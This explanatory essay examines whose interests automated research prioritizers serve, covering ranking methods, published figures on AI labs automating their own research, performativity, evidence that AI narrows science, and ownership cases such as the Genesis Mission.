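# Whose interests an automated research prioritizer would serve in AI and alignment science

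## What an automated research prioritizer does and who sets it up

An automated research prioritizer is an AI system that scores or ranks research proposals, questions or directions to help people or other AI systems decide what to work on first. It can start from a list of possible projects or write the list itself. Many current versions run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Others use statistics from very large collections of published papers.

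Khosrowi's *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, a philosophical paper on research prioritizers, separates execution tasks, where people fix the goal and a system searches for the answer, from agenda-setting tasks, where somebody still has to pick the goal. Scientists have used machine learning for longer on execution tasks. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which biologists had long since decided were worth knowing. A prioritizer takes on agenda-setting tasks. Its builders usually argue that the scientific literature has grown so large, and fields so specialised, that researchers overlook promising connections. "Pursuitworthiness" means how much a research direction deserves pursuit, as distinct from how likely anyone is to pursue it.

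Alignment science is research on making AI systems act as intended and on detecting when they do not. Researchers might study why a chatbot gives dangerous instructions when a user disguises the request, or look for signs that a model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. Computing power, money and skilled people are scarce, so a laboratory that backs one project delays others, and the people those projects would have protected have to wait. Ranking projects therefore favours some interests over others, and the people who design the system decide much of this before it scores anything.

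### One ranking from start to finish

*HybridQuestion* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually complete ranking of this kind. Working in Beijing, the team set out to name the top ten scientific questions for 2026 across artificial intelligence, physics, chemistry, biology and economics. The ranking in each field ended with ten finalists, and the top two made the list.

They began with the candidate pool, the set of proposals that a system receives or generates. They used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly literature, to compute a "hotness" score for research keywords. The score rises with the frequency of a keyword and its close neighbours. They collected highly cited papers on the highest-scoring keywords and added a survey of media and industry trends by two AI research tools, one American and one Chinese. Six language models, three from each country, then read this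 material and proposed 100 questions apiece. Each model cast 100 votes over the combined 600, and the 100 questions with the most votes went forward. A question far from any fashionable keyword had little chance of entering the pool, and the models could vote only on questions already in it.

Here the developers set the limits of the pool, including its five fields, using the scope of the Nobel and Turing prizes as a guide. By contrast, a foundation that ranks grant applications shapes its pool through its call for proposals, and a scientist using a research tool does so by typing in a problem.

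Developers next choose a prediction target, the measurable quantity that a system learns or is tested to predict. Nobody can directly measure how much a question deserves an answer, so they use a stand-in. Khosrowi's survey of the field describes several. Some systems predict whether two concepts that no paper has yet joined, such as a technique and an application, will appear together in future work. Others predict which unexplored pairs will draw many citations. A third group predicts expert interest. For SciMuse, one such system, 110 research group leaders of Germany's Max Planck Society scored 4,400 machine-written ideas, and its developers trained models to predict such scores for new ideas. The leaders gave nearly a quarter of the ideas a 4 or 5 out of 5, and 394 ideas, about 9% of the total, received a 5.

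The developer nearly always makes this choice, and the available data narrow it. Citation records exist for millions of papers, while no comparable record exists of harms that a line of safety research prevented. Khosrowi adds that publication data cover only the research that somebody funded, finished and got into print, so a model that learns from them learns what scientists tend to do. For a recommender that can be the wrong lesson, since the most useful tip may be a promising project that nobody would otherwise start. Sourati and Evans, in a 2023 system that Khosrowi describes, went after exactly those cases in materials science and biomedicine by modelling which researchers were placed to make which discoveries. (Khosrowi's larger worry is performativity, the effect by which a prediction changes the thing it predicts.)

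Somebody then has to judge the candidates. A rater is a person whose judgments train or test the system; many designs add AI judges or replace the raters with them. In Zhao and colleagues' first round, 30 graduate students and 70 AI agents, each agent with its own invented specialism and background, could approve as many of the 100 questions as they liked. Each ballot counted equally, which the paper describes as giving humans and AI equal weight, but the agents held 70 of the 100 ballots and all ran on a single model, GPT-5. The developers recruited the students and wrote the procedure that produced the agents. A funder with its own review panel would make a similar choice when it appoints the panel.

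A weight is a number that sets how much one criterion or judge counts against another. In the second round, ten professors and 30 AI agents each distributed ten votes among the 30 surviving questions, and the developers chose to count each professor's vote seven times. This raised the professors' share of the total from 25% to 70%. Five professors who agreed on a question gave it 35 points, more than all 30 agents together could give.

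After aggregation, the arithmetic that combines all these judgments into one ranking, a person has to decide whether to fund or run anything. Zhao and colleagues published their lists as guidance for researchers and policymakers, who remain free to ignore them. In a company, research managers make this decision, and in a foundation, grant staff do. They also set the budget, which matters because a ranking only puts projects in order. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that in a sample week of July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, spent about 6% of its AI research computing power on safety work. A prioritizer that ranked only alignment projects would divide that 6% without affecting its size.

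### Weighted sums and tournaments

Developers commonly aggregate in one of two ways. In a weighted sum, each proposal gets a score on each criterion, the system multiplies every score by that criterion's weight, and it adds up the results:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Suppose two invented proposals are scored out of ten on usefulness for decisions and on soundness of method. Proposal A gets 9 and 4, and proposal B gets 5 and 7. With weights of 0.6 on usefulness and 0.4 on method, A totals 7.0 and B 5.8. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, A falls to 5.5 and B rises to 6.4. The order flips when the weight on usefulness drops below three sevenths, about 0.43, even though the scores stay the same. The merit of this method is that anyone who can see the weights can repeat the calculation and find where the order changes.

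The alternative is a tournament. Judges see two proposals at a time and pick the better one, and a rating system converts the wins and losses into a ranking. The usual system is Elo, familiar from chess. *DataTrace* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, sets out the standard formulas. If proposals i and j have ratings Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the expected score of i, which works as its predicted chance of winning, is

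p = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

and after the match its new rating is

Rᵢ′ = Rᵢ + K(y − p)

where y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K, the step size, limits how far one result can move a rating.

If two ideas both start at 1200 and K is 32, each has an expected score of 0.5. The winner gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points and moves to 1216, while the loser drops to 1184. Unexpected results change ratings more. An idea at 1400 that meets one at 1200 has an expected score of 0.76, so it gains only about 8 points by winning and loses about 24 if the judge prefers the other idea. After enough matches, the ratings settle into an order.

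Google's AI co-scientist, a set of cooperating AI agents that proposes hypotheses to scientists, ranks them this way. According to Google DeepMind (2026), a generation agent proposes hypotheses from the literature, a proximity agent groups similar ones together, and a reflection agent reviews them for correctness, quality and novelty. A ranking agent then compares hypotheses in pairs, with simulated debates, in what the company calls an "idea tournament". The system also summarises why ideas win or lose, and the other agents use the summary to write and improve the next batch. The standards used for ranking therefore affect which hypotheses are proposed as well as their order.

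The user supplies the goal. In the version described in Google's *Gemini for Science*, a researcher works with the tool to define a research challenge before the tournament starts. In the co-scientist's best-known trial, a group at Imperial College London asked it about a mechanism of gene transfer in bacteria that the group had worked out in the laboratory but not yet published. Khosrowi recounts that the top-ranked hypothesis matched the confirmed answer. This is decent evidence that the tournament can rank a correct answer first once people have chosen the question, but it doesn't show whether such a system can tell which questions are worth asking, which is the harder part of a prioritizer's job.

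Tournaments can use human judges too. *Ideation Arena* (2026) ranked AI systems by Elo scores based on experts' comparisons of their research ideas. One research agent rated 177 points above the bare language model it ran on, which on the standard formula means that experts would prefer its idea about 73% of the time. Experts could also answer that both ideas were bad, and the paper checks how the ranking changes when it treats those verdicts separately. This is a sensible precaution because a plain tournament produces a winner even if every idea is bad. Ratings from different tournaments are comparable only if the pools, judges and settings match.

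Much of the method's appeal is that most judges find it easier to compare two ideas than to score each out of ten. The drawback is that nobody has to write down any weights. A judge who prefers a novel but doubtful idea to a dull and feasible one has weighed novelty against feasibility, but the record shows only which idea won. Whoever writes the judge's instructions influences that trade-off without stating it as a number, so a user who disagrees has no weights to adjust.

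### The Unjournal's dashboard

A small public prototype shows most of these choices. The Unjournal commissions independent evaluations of research papers, mainly in economics and quantitative social science. *Potentially impactful research* (david_reinstein, 2026) announced a dashboard that uses AI to help the organisation decide which papers to send out for review. The dashboard automatically gathers recent papers from sources including the NBER and CEPR economics working-paper series, the economics section of arXiv, links on the Effective Altruism Forum and Anthropic's research page. Models, mostly from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, then score each paper on four published criteria: decision relevance, prominence, timing value and methodological potential.

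A score estimates the expected value of commissioning an independent review of a paper, and david_reinstein warns readers not to treat it as a grade of the paper's quality. A famous paper with a doubtful method might deserve a high score because so many people rely on it.

By late August 2026 the team had extended the tool, and visitors can now set their own weights. Where human ratings of a paper exist, the default score combines them with the AI's, using a formula the team calls ad hoc. Users can switch between the priority score and a second score for how important, rigorous and useful the research itself might be. The team labels papers it found through deliberate searches, for example on the economics of animal welfare, so that users don't mistake a topic it sought out for one that dominates the literature. On a calibration page, people can rate example papers before they see the existing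 scores, then flag scores that look wrong. The system also links 363 papers to a collection of about 286 forum posts, comments and open questions that decisions might depend on.

The quality of the scores is still uncertain. In April david_reinstein described many of the suggestions as mediocre and believed that the models saw only abstracts and publication details. In August a forum commenter, Bob Kubinec, recommended testing how much the scores change with the wording of the instructions. david_reinstein replied that he had focused mainly on agreement between humans and the AI, and a first page on stability followed in September. The Unjournal is both the developer of the tool and the funder of the reviews. It chose the sources, the target, the criteria and the default weights, and its people still decide what to commission. Outsiders can see the settings and change some of them for themselves.

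### How far laboratories hand over the choice of problems

The companies that build the most capable AI models now use those models for much of their research labour, and they publish some figures on it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 6 September, claims that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It says that people "still set our research priorities" and "judge which ideas and results to pursue". OpenAI also sorted the output of its coding agents between January and August by phase of research, using a list from the research group Epoch AI. The first phase, "Decide", covers what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' text.

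That last measure could understate how much agents influence priorities, because a recommendation to drop a project fits in one line, while the code for a single experiment can run to thousands. OpenAI's figures on steering are more informative. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

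Anthropic followed on 17 September with an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of that work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. The scale, also from Epoch AI, runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, full autonomy. "Leads" is level 4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision, so a person has normally decided what the task is. Mint explains that only at level 5 would the system itself identify a problem and determine what work was needed. Anthropic reports no work at that level in any area it measured. Claude's share of level 4 work could in principle grow much larger while people still chose every problem.

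Anthropic had taken a similar position in June. Its *When AI builds itself* describes a growing delegation of AI development to AI systems but adds that a system able to design its own successor does not yet exist. The company sees itself on a path where efficiency keeps rising and humans keep control of direction, one of several futures it sketches, as The Decoder reported. It thinks people still have to supply "research taste", the ability to pick the right problems and spot dead ends. In an alignment experiment from April, nine AI agents received a safety problem, then proposed their own hypotheses and ran the experiments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. People chose the problem, but the agents chose what to try within it, which is already prioritization on a small scale.

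Until November, the companies themselves were the only source for all of this. Then METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a review of Anthropic based on internal data and staff interviews. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* adds that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, citing commercial confidentiality and the risk of helping other developers go faster, and METR told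 readers that they would have to trust its judgment more than usual.

Scientists outside the laboratories also seem to keep the choice of questions largely to themselves. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* reports Anthropic's breakdown, by type of task, of 207,000 research sessions with its products from August and September 2026. Coming up with ideas and hypotheses made up 4.2% of sessions with Claude and 2.1% of those with Claude Code, the company's programming tool, although researchers spend about 7.1% of their working time on it. Data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions, compared with 27.6% of working time. Session counts have the same flaw as OpenAI's word counts, since a single conversation about what to study next can redirect a year of work.

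## The view that it serves whoever states the goal

Most builders of research prioritizers intend scientists to choose their own question and ask the system only for promising ways to answer it. On this view the system is a tool that serves whoever states the goal. When a charity for a rare disease asks which treatments are worth testing, the ranking serves the charity's patients. When a laboratory asks how to stop its chatbot from giving dangerous instructions, the ranking serves that purpose, and anyone who thinks the laboratory has the wrong priorities should take that up with the laboratory.

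### What the builders claim

The case for the tool starts from the amount there is to read. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, found that the number of AI papers appearing each month doubled roughly every 23 months. Specialists mostly read within their own field, so two findings that together answer a question can be in print for years before anyone connects them. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, retell the classic example. One body of research linked Raynaud's disorder, which restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes, to viscous blood, and another showed that fish oil makes blood less viscous. No scientist was in a position to connect them until the information scientist Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, which experiments later supported. People already agreed that the disorder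 was worth relieving and lacked only a way to do it.

Krenn and colleagues want a program that finds such routes for AI researchers. They extracted 64,719 concepts from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 AI papers from 1992 to 2020, and linked two concepts whenever a title or abstract contained both. The resulting network had nearly 18 million links. They then tested ten methods on the network as it stood one, three or five years before 2021. Each method received 10 million pairs of concepts that no paper had yet linked, and ranked them by how likely researchers were to link them by 2021.

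The score for this task is the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen pair that researchers did join above a randomly chosen pair that they did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best methods reached 0.93, and they passed 0.995 on pairs that at least three papers later joined. These high scores overstate the list's usefulness as a guide to what to read, because only about 1 to 3% of the pairs became links. If 2% did, and a method with an AUC of about 0.93 flagged 85% of the true pairs and 15% of the false ones, about nine in ten of the flagged pairs would be wrong, although the top of the list would be more accurate.

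Sourati and Evans model science as a network of materials, properties and the researchers who have published on them. Their method takes random walks through this network, for example from a property to a paper, then to one of the paper's authors, then to another material she has studied. The materials it reaches often are ones that some working scientist could plausibly connect with the property. Trained on literature up to 2001 and checked against later papers, the method was about twice as precise for energy-related materials as a model that learned only from the text of abstracts. For COVID-19, 36% to 38% of the therapies and vaccines it suggested entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% for the text-only model.

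They then turned the method around to look for good ideas that scientists would miss, which they call "alien" hypotheses. A number β, between −1 and 1, sets how the system treats the crowd. Negative values favour materials close to the experts' experience, and positive values favour distant ones. At zero only scientific plausibility counts, and at either extreme plausibility drops out. One formula with these properties is

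score = (1 − |β|) × plausibility + β × distance from the experts

Suppose material A scores 0.9 for plausibility and 0.1 for distance, and material B scores 0.7 and 0.9. At β = 0, A leads 0.9 to 0.7. At β = 0.25, B leads 0.75 to 0.70.

Since hardly anyone has tested the alien hypotheses, Sourati and Evans scored them with established theory, such as physical calculations for energy materials and maps of interacting proteins for diseases. As β rose past zero, the chance that scientists would publish the same idea dropped sharply, but the average theoretical score held up until β was nearly 0.4. They name 0.2 to 0.3 as the most consistently promising range. This is good evidence that a system can find worthwhile ideas that scientists are unlikely to publish themselves, though the theoretical scores are also predictions, and they covered only about 45% of the properties studied.

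Google's AI co-scientist fits the tool view most closely, because the user states the goal in ordinary language. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a collaborator for a "scientist-in-the-loop". The system turns the scientist's goal, preferences and constraints into criteria for its tournament. The default criteria are agreement with the stated goal, plausibility, novelty, testability and safety. Scientists can add criteria, contribute hypotheses and revise the goal during a run.

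In the system's leukaemia trial, specialists decided which proposals went to the laboratory. Cancer doctors received 30 top-ranked proposals for existing drugs and chose five to test, of which three inhibited leukaemia cells. Experts then picked three drugs from a later list of candidates with no earlier preclinical evidence, and one of those worked on several cell lines. The evidence on the ranking is weaker. The system produces its own tournament ratings, and when experts ranked its output against that of three other AI models on 11 research goals, its average position was 2.36 out of 4, compared with 2.5 for random ranking. Gottweis and colleagues call for larger studies.

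A careful defender of the tool view would add a rule about responsibility. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) recommends that AI may suggest questions, but that a named researcher should take responsibility for each one pursued, be able to explain why it is worth pursuing, and have real authority to reject the system's proposals. The researcher's choice should also stay within priorities that stakeholders set. If people follow that rule, the prioritizer looks much like a well-read assistant.

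### From likely to worthwhile

Khosrowi doubts that the division of labour is so clean. In the March 2026 version of his paper, he criticises builders for moving between predicting research and recommending it. Krenn and colleagues, for example, describe predicting what scientists will work on as a crucial first step towards suggesting topics. Khosrowi calls this a naturalistic fallacy, an inference from how things are to how they ought to be. The fact that researchers will probably combine two ideas is not by itself a reason to think they should. Likewise, an alien hypothesis isn't worth pursuing just because everyone has overlooked it, since they may have overlooked it because it is useless.

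Krenn and colleagues concede part of this. They write that predicting a link does not show how important the connection is, and they suggest adding a forecast of success such as citations. But citations don't reliably measure importance either, because researchers cite papers for reasons other than merit.

Khosrowi also objects that a model trained to predict whether a paper will join concepts A and B learns about more than the merit of the connection. The outcome also depends on available funding, the visibility of earlier work, the power of interested researchers to set agendas, and whether experts in A know experts in B. A model that ignored these factors would predict worse, so training rewards it for learning them. As a result, these factors help shape the ranking a user receives after stating a goal.

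The builders' own results bear him out. One of the simplest methods that Krenn and colleagues tested has no settings to train. It scores a pair by adding up the links each concept already has:

s = kᵢ + kⱼ

where kᵢ and kⱼ are the numbers of links. This plain measure of popularity beat some of the models that learned from data. Part of Sourati and Evans's gain in accuracy came from information about who had worked on what and with whom, and it mattered most where the literature was sparse. In alignment science, which is young and in places thinly published, a model trained the same way might put a project high on the list because two well-connected groups were about to start it anyway.

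Khosrowi sets three conditions for counting a recommendation as a good intervention in research. People must be able to tell which values it promotes, including the choice of target and whatever that target correlates with. The relevant community must agree that those values and targets are appropriate. And the recommendation must actually advance them. He thinks existing systems fail the first condition. The Unjournal's dashboard partly meets it by publishing its criteria and letting users adjust the weights, but a reader who can see that "prominence" counts still can't see everything that makes a paper prominent.

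A defender could answer that people should fix the values first and then ask the system for the best route. Khosrowi calls this conditioning and objects mainly that researchers often work out their goals as they go. Work on machine learning, for example, raised questions about bias, fairness and explainability that changed what researchers tried to build. A team that had fixed accuracy as its goal and followed the best route to it might have had little reason to ask about fairness. He adds that hidden values in the ranking are hard to check against the user's own, and that researchers seeking publications or funding have strong incentives to follow a recommendation without much reflection.

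This objection has less force against a system that lets people change course. Khosrowi grants that the co-scientist may be an exception to his complaint that users can't state their values to these systems. He worries instead that other values could enter during its long internal rounds of debate and revision without the user noticing. For example, if novelty is a default criterion, a hospital that badly needs an old trial repeated has to know to switch that criterion off. Khosrowi also discusses, without endorsing, the view that no better interface would help because only people can make a discovery significant.

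### When a ranking changes what it predicts

Even a user with settled goals and visible weights faces the problem of performativity, which is that a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. Khosrowi gives two examples from outside science. In one, an economic model predicts that a bank will run short of cash, and the prediction comes true because customers withdraw their money. In the other, an epidemic model predicts many deaths, and people stay at home in response, so fewer die. Researchers can also react to a ranking in ways that confirm or undermine it. Some will follow it, and others will avoid its top entries to escape competition and be first with something else.

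Khosrowi sorts the possible effects by drawing a map of all possible discoveries, divided into those worth pursuing and those not. Two overlapping regions extend across both halves, one containing the discoveries people would make without the machines and the other those they would make with them. He derives five effects from how the regions overlap. The table uses a hypothetical laboratory with room for ten projects a year, which would choose six worthwhile projects and four poor ones without a prioritizer.

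| Effect | What the ranking does to research | The invented laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceleration | People do sooner what they would have done anyway | Keeps five projects, four of them worthwhile |
| Expansion | People take up worthwhile projects that they would have missed | Adds three |
| Misdirection | People take up poor projects that they would have left alone | Adds two |
| Foreclosure | People give up worthwhile projects that they would have pursued | Drops two |
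| Prevention | People give up poor projects that they would have pursued | Drops three |

The laboratory ends up with seven worthwhile projects instead of six, so by a simple count the ranking helped. But if the two foreclosed projects were its only work on how chatbots affect teenagers in distress, and the three new ones all concern software security, then one group gains while another, which had no part in stating the goal, loses. Khosrowi argues that any verdict on a prioritizer depends on a view of how much each effect matters. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that everyone agrees which projects belong in which half of the map.

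Performativity undermines the usual evidence that these systems work. Krenn and colleagues, and Sourati and Evans, tested their methods on past research, which the predictions could not have influenced. Success on those tests is evidence that a model has picked up how scientists choose topics, and perhaps something about the world. Once researchers start to follow the ranking, a forecast can succeed because they followed it. If two systems each forecast which ten of 100 proposals people will work on, one by careful analysis and the other by lottery, a funder that pays for whatever its system picks will make either forecast come true. The funder could not tell from accuracy alone which system it had. It would need to know what researchers would have done without the ranking and how those projects would have turned out, and normal use leaves no record of either.

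Some predictions avoid this problem because acting on them can't make them true. Researchers may test a drug on leukaemia cells only because the system recommended it, but that won't make the drug kill the cells. The problem is worst when the system predicts human attention, such as citations, expert interest or the appearance of a new topic. A prioritizer for alignment science would probably have to rely on such targets, because there is little record of prevented harms.

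### Evidence that AI tools narrow research

The best large-scale evidence on how AI shifts the choice of topics is indirect, since it concerns AI methods in general. Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology for *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2026). They trained a language model to identify from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. Against expert labels, it scored 0.875 on a measure that combines missed papers with false alarms. It found 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75% of the total.

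To measure breadth, they used another model to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew batches of papers and measured the "diameter" each batch covered, which they call knowledge extent. The median for AI papers was 4.63% smaller than for other papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

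Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations, and came to lead projects 1.37 years earlier than those who did not. But papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to engage with one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues describe "lonely crowds" around popular topics. A prioritizer could therefore serve every user well by that user's own standards while the field as a whole covers a narrower range of topics.

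They found that funding priority and a topic's earlier impact were almost unrelated to where scientists adopted AI, while the amount of available data seemed to matter a great deal. This slightly shifts the emphasis of Khosrowi's list. Money and connections may distort what a prioritizer learns, but a shortage of data may be the bigger reason why a question never reaches the top of its ranking. In alignment science, this would favour studying chatbot transcripts, which exist in bulk, over loss of human control, for which there are few records.

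Hao and colleagues say that they cannot fully establish cause and effect, and scientists who like data-rich topics may be more likely to take up AI. The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics than it used to. Many of the papers used older statistical techniques, and the findings on language models are preliminary. The study also excludes computer science, where much alignment research appears, and the tools it counts mostly analysed data for people who had already chosen their question.

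Later work has found mostly similar results. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) also finds that AI-based papers from 2004 to 2024 concentrate on fewer topics than other papers. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) examined 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science. It found that language models at first widened the range of research in medicine and later narrowed it.

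An experiment with AI-written research ideas comes closer to a prioritizer. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, used five agent frameworks and five language models to generate 219,655 ideas. The ideas clustered more tightly than human papers in the same area, stayed much closer to the literature the agents had started from than later human work did, and matched future human research less well. The alien hypotheses Sourati and Evans were after would also match future human research poorly, but because they stray further from existing work than people do, whereas these ideas strayed less. Tang and Yang studied what the agents generate, though, and a ranking system with a wide candidate pool could in principle pick out the few unusual ideas.

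### The builders' reply and how to test it

Builders can accept all of this and still defend the tool, because narrowing is a setting they can change, as Sourati and Evans's β is meant to allow. Their earlier paper, *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences* (2021), questioned whether AI that mimics human scientists is the best investment when the world has tens of millions of scientists and engineers. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) argues further that "alien" AI can make science more diverse by combining experience and literature that no single living scientist has. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* treats the narrowing as evidence about current tools and suggests that more capable ones could deliberately vary their assumptions and methods. Models by the economist Gans, as described in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026),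 also imply that AI of limited power draws scientists towards incremental work, and that only sufficiently capable AI draws them towards novel work.

They can also point out that researchers crowd into the same topics without automated help. In Krenn and colleagues' network, a small share of concepts accounted for a growing share of the links well before chatbots existed. If human choice is already narrow, a prioritizer only has to do better than that. Khosrowi answers such arguments by saying that automation standardises a bias and spreads it. Researchers with different blind spots cover more ground between them than the same number who all consult one system.

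The reply is persuasive about what a prioritizer could do but much weaker on how people will use it. Someone has to set it to avoid the crowd, and Hao and colleagues' figures suggest that individuals gain more by staying with the crowd. Sourati and Evans also worry that their system, if set to mimic the crowd, could become a "scoop-machine" that lets its users seize results other scientists were about to reach, though they expect the problem to fade if everyone has such a system. They could check their system's alien ideas against accepted theory, but alignment science has no accepted formula for scoring an untried project.

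Khosrowi calls for simulations in which a network of artificial researchers responds to recommendations, and for experiments on how these systems affect the speed, diversity and originality of research. A randomised trial could settle much of the dispute. A large funder would assign whole research communities to different conditions, because colleagues in the same field would otherwise share their rankings. Some communities would get no ranking, some the system's ranking, some a ranking from the same system set to avoid crowded topics, and some a shuffled list that looked like a real ranking. Everyone would know in advance that some lists were shuffled. In every group, the funder would also support a few low-ranked proposals chosen by lottery, to learn what the ranking would have excluded.

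Several years later, reviewers who had not seen the rankings would judge the results against criteria fixed at the start, and the funder would measure the spread of topics in each group. If researchers followed the shuffled list as faithfully as the real one, and the real one led to no better results, its apparent accuracy would have come mostly from steering researchers' choices. If the real ranking produced better work without narrowing the range of topics, that would be the evidence the tool view now lacks. If it produced better work but narrowed the range, people would still disagree about whether the improvement was worth the lost variety.

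Such a trial would test Khosrowi's third condition, whether recommendations advance the agreed values, but it would have to assume that people already agree on them. For alignment science, the reviewers would need an outcome they could check, perhaps whether a new testing method catches faults that researchers have planted in a model. The funder would still have to choose which faults to plant, and a laboratory might well choose different faults than a user harmed by its chatbot.

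## The view that it serves whoever owns it

On the ownership view, who controls a scientist's access to the system matters more than how she words her goal. The owner picks the model, the data and the default criteria, decides who gets an account, and often controls the computing power and laboratories needed to carry out the recommended research. Even if nobody rigs the system and its advice is honest and useful, the owner's interests can still narrow the options she chooses among.

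In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), researchers gave an AI agent a research area in one or two sentences and left it to choose the question and produce the paper, which it did in five consecutive runs. In earlier development runs, the same model chose to study caches and document retrieval when the area was computer science, and turned to societal problems after the researchers changed one sentence. They tested one model a handful of times, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that whoever writes that sentence has a large say in the agenda, and in a big organisation that person works for the owner.

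### How questions fade without a ban

*The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) makes the broader case. Jeannot, a researcher at the French computing institute Inria, begins by observing that science has never had a single agenda. Governments, funding agencies and fashion all influence it, but thousands of researchers also follow their own curiosity, some of them into subjects that no committee endorsed. He credits this arrangement with the discovery of penicillin and of the link between the bacterium *H. pylori* and peptic ulcers.

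A large AI platform for research has only a few builders. If most science comes to run through such platforms, Jeannot argues, the builders' priorities will replace the scattered priorities that guide research now. Questions outside the platform will become slower to answer, less visible and harder to fund, even if the builders forbid nothing. Suppose a platform lets materials scientists test an idea in a week, while ecologists need a year. The materials scientists publish more, so their work makes up more of the journals and of the data used to train the next prioritizer. A funder sees them producing results much faster and moves money towards their field, which slows the ecologists further.

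A hypothetical example shows how quickly this could happen. Two fields split a budget equally and produce the same amount of research per dollar. A platform then doubles what the first field produces per dollar, and the funder divides each new budget in proportion to the previous round's output. The first field's share of the budget rises from 50% to 67%, then 80%, then 89%, even though nobody decided to cut the second field and its researchers work as well as before. The shift depends on the funder's rule, so guaranteeing the second field half the money would stop it immediately, although that field would still produce half as much research as the first.

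Limits on access can also narrow the research agenda. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that scientists may have to justify a research direction before they get scarce computing power, and that AI agents built to maximise utility may favour the problems of majority groups or of the richest societies. Jeannot adds that outsiders help build platforms they can't use, because the platforms absorb their published papers. His essay relies heavily on one example and contains no measurements of any of this.

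### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is a US government programme to build a national AI platform for science at the Department of Energy. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with *Executive Order 14363* (2025), which describes a "race for global technology dominance" in AI. The mission aims to speed up discovery, strengthen national security, secure "energy dominance", make workers more productive and get more from public research spending. The Department of Energy wants to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

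Trump's order gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 challenges across priority fields that included advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors. The president's science adviser would then review the list with other federal agencies, which could propose additions. Participating agencies must use the platform for research that fits the final list. Every year the secretary updates the list to reflect progress, new national needs and "alignment with my Administration's research and development priorities", an unusually open statement by an owner that the agenda should follow its own priorities. Scientists outside government can join as partners, but the order gives them no formal part in drawing up the list.

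The 26 challenges in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* match those aims. Eight concern nuclear weapons and nuclear security. Others cover data centres, microelectronics, critical minerals, the electricity grid, and the extraction of oil, gas and geothermal energy. But the list also includes curiosity-driven research, with one challenge on dark matter and why the universe contains more matter than antimatter.

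Jeannot claims that the mission deliberately omits climate science. He is right about the omission, since none of the 26 challenges is about climate change. The nearest, "Predicting U.S. Water for Energy", covers clouds, water flows and the water cycle and draws on the U.S. Department of Energy's Earth system model, so it might also improve climate models. But it aims at forecasts of weeks to years, whereas climate change unfolds over decades, and the department justifies it mainly by the water that energy production needs. The challenges on nuclear power and fusion could cut emissions, though the department argues for them on cost, supply and security. By November 2026 the department described the portfolio as also covering health and space, but still featured no climate project.

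The motive is harder to establish. Jeannot reasonably infers it from the administration's wider record, including its withdrawal from international climate commitments, but neither Trump's order nor the department's list explains the omission. Climate research is also an awkward example of his mechanism because, by his own account, the administration downgraded the field directly. If American climate science shrinks, direct cuts would explain it at least as well as a gradual loss of speed and visibility.

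It is also unclear whether Genesis is big enough to displace other ways of doing science. Jeannot writes of tens of billions of dollars. The U.S. Department of Energy has announced $293 million to support work on the challenges, and in July 2026 it reported more than $800 million in commitments from partners (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). Neither sum includes the value of the existing laboratories and supercomputers. Genesis also isn't quite a research prioritizer, since officials chose the challenges and the AI agents mostly work within them. But it does show an owner limiting the candidate pool before any system ranks the candidates.

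### Companies as owners

State and commercial owners would probably narrow the pool of research in different ways. King (2026) writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that state-controlled systems may put national power, security or industrial competitiveness first, while company-controlled ones may favour profitable products over neglected diseases, environmental protection and basic knowledge. King helped build Adam, a robot that formed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast. He also worries that a company whose system screens enormous numbers of molecules could use patents to claim whole areas of possible discovery, making it harder for other researchers to work there.

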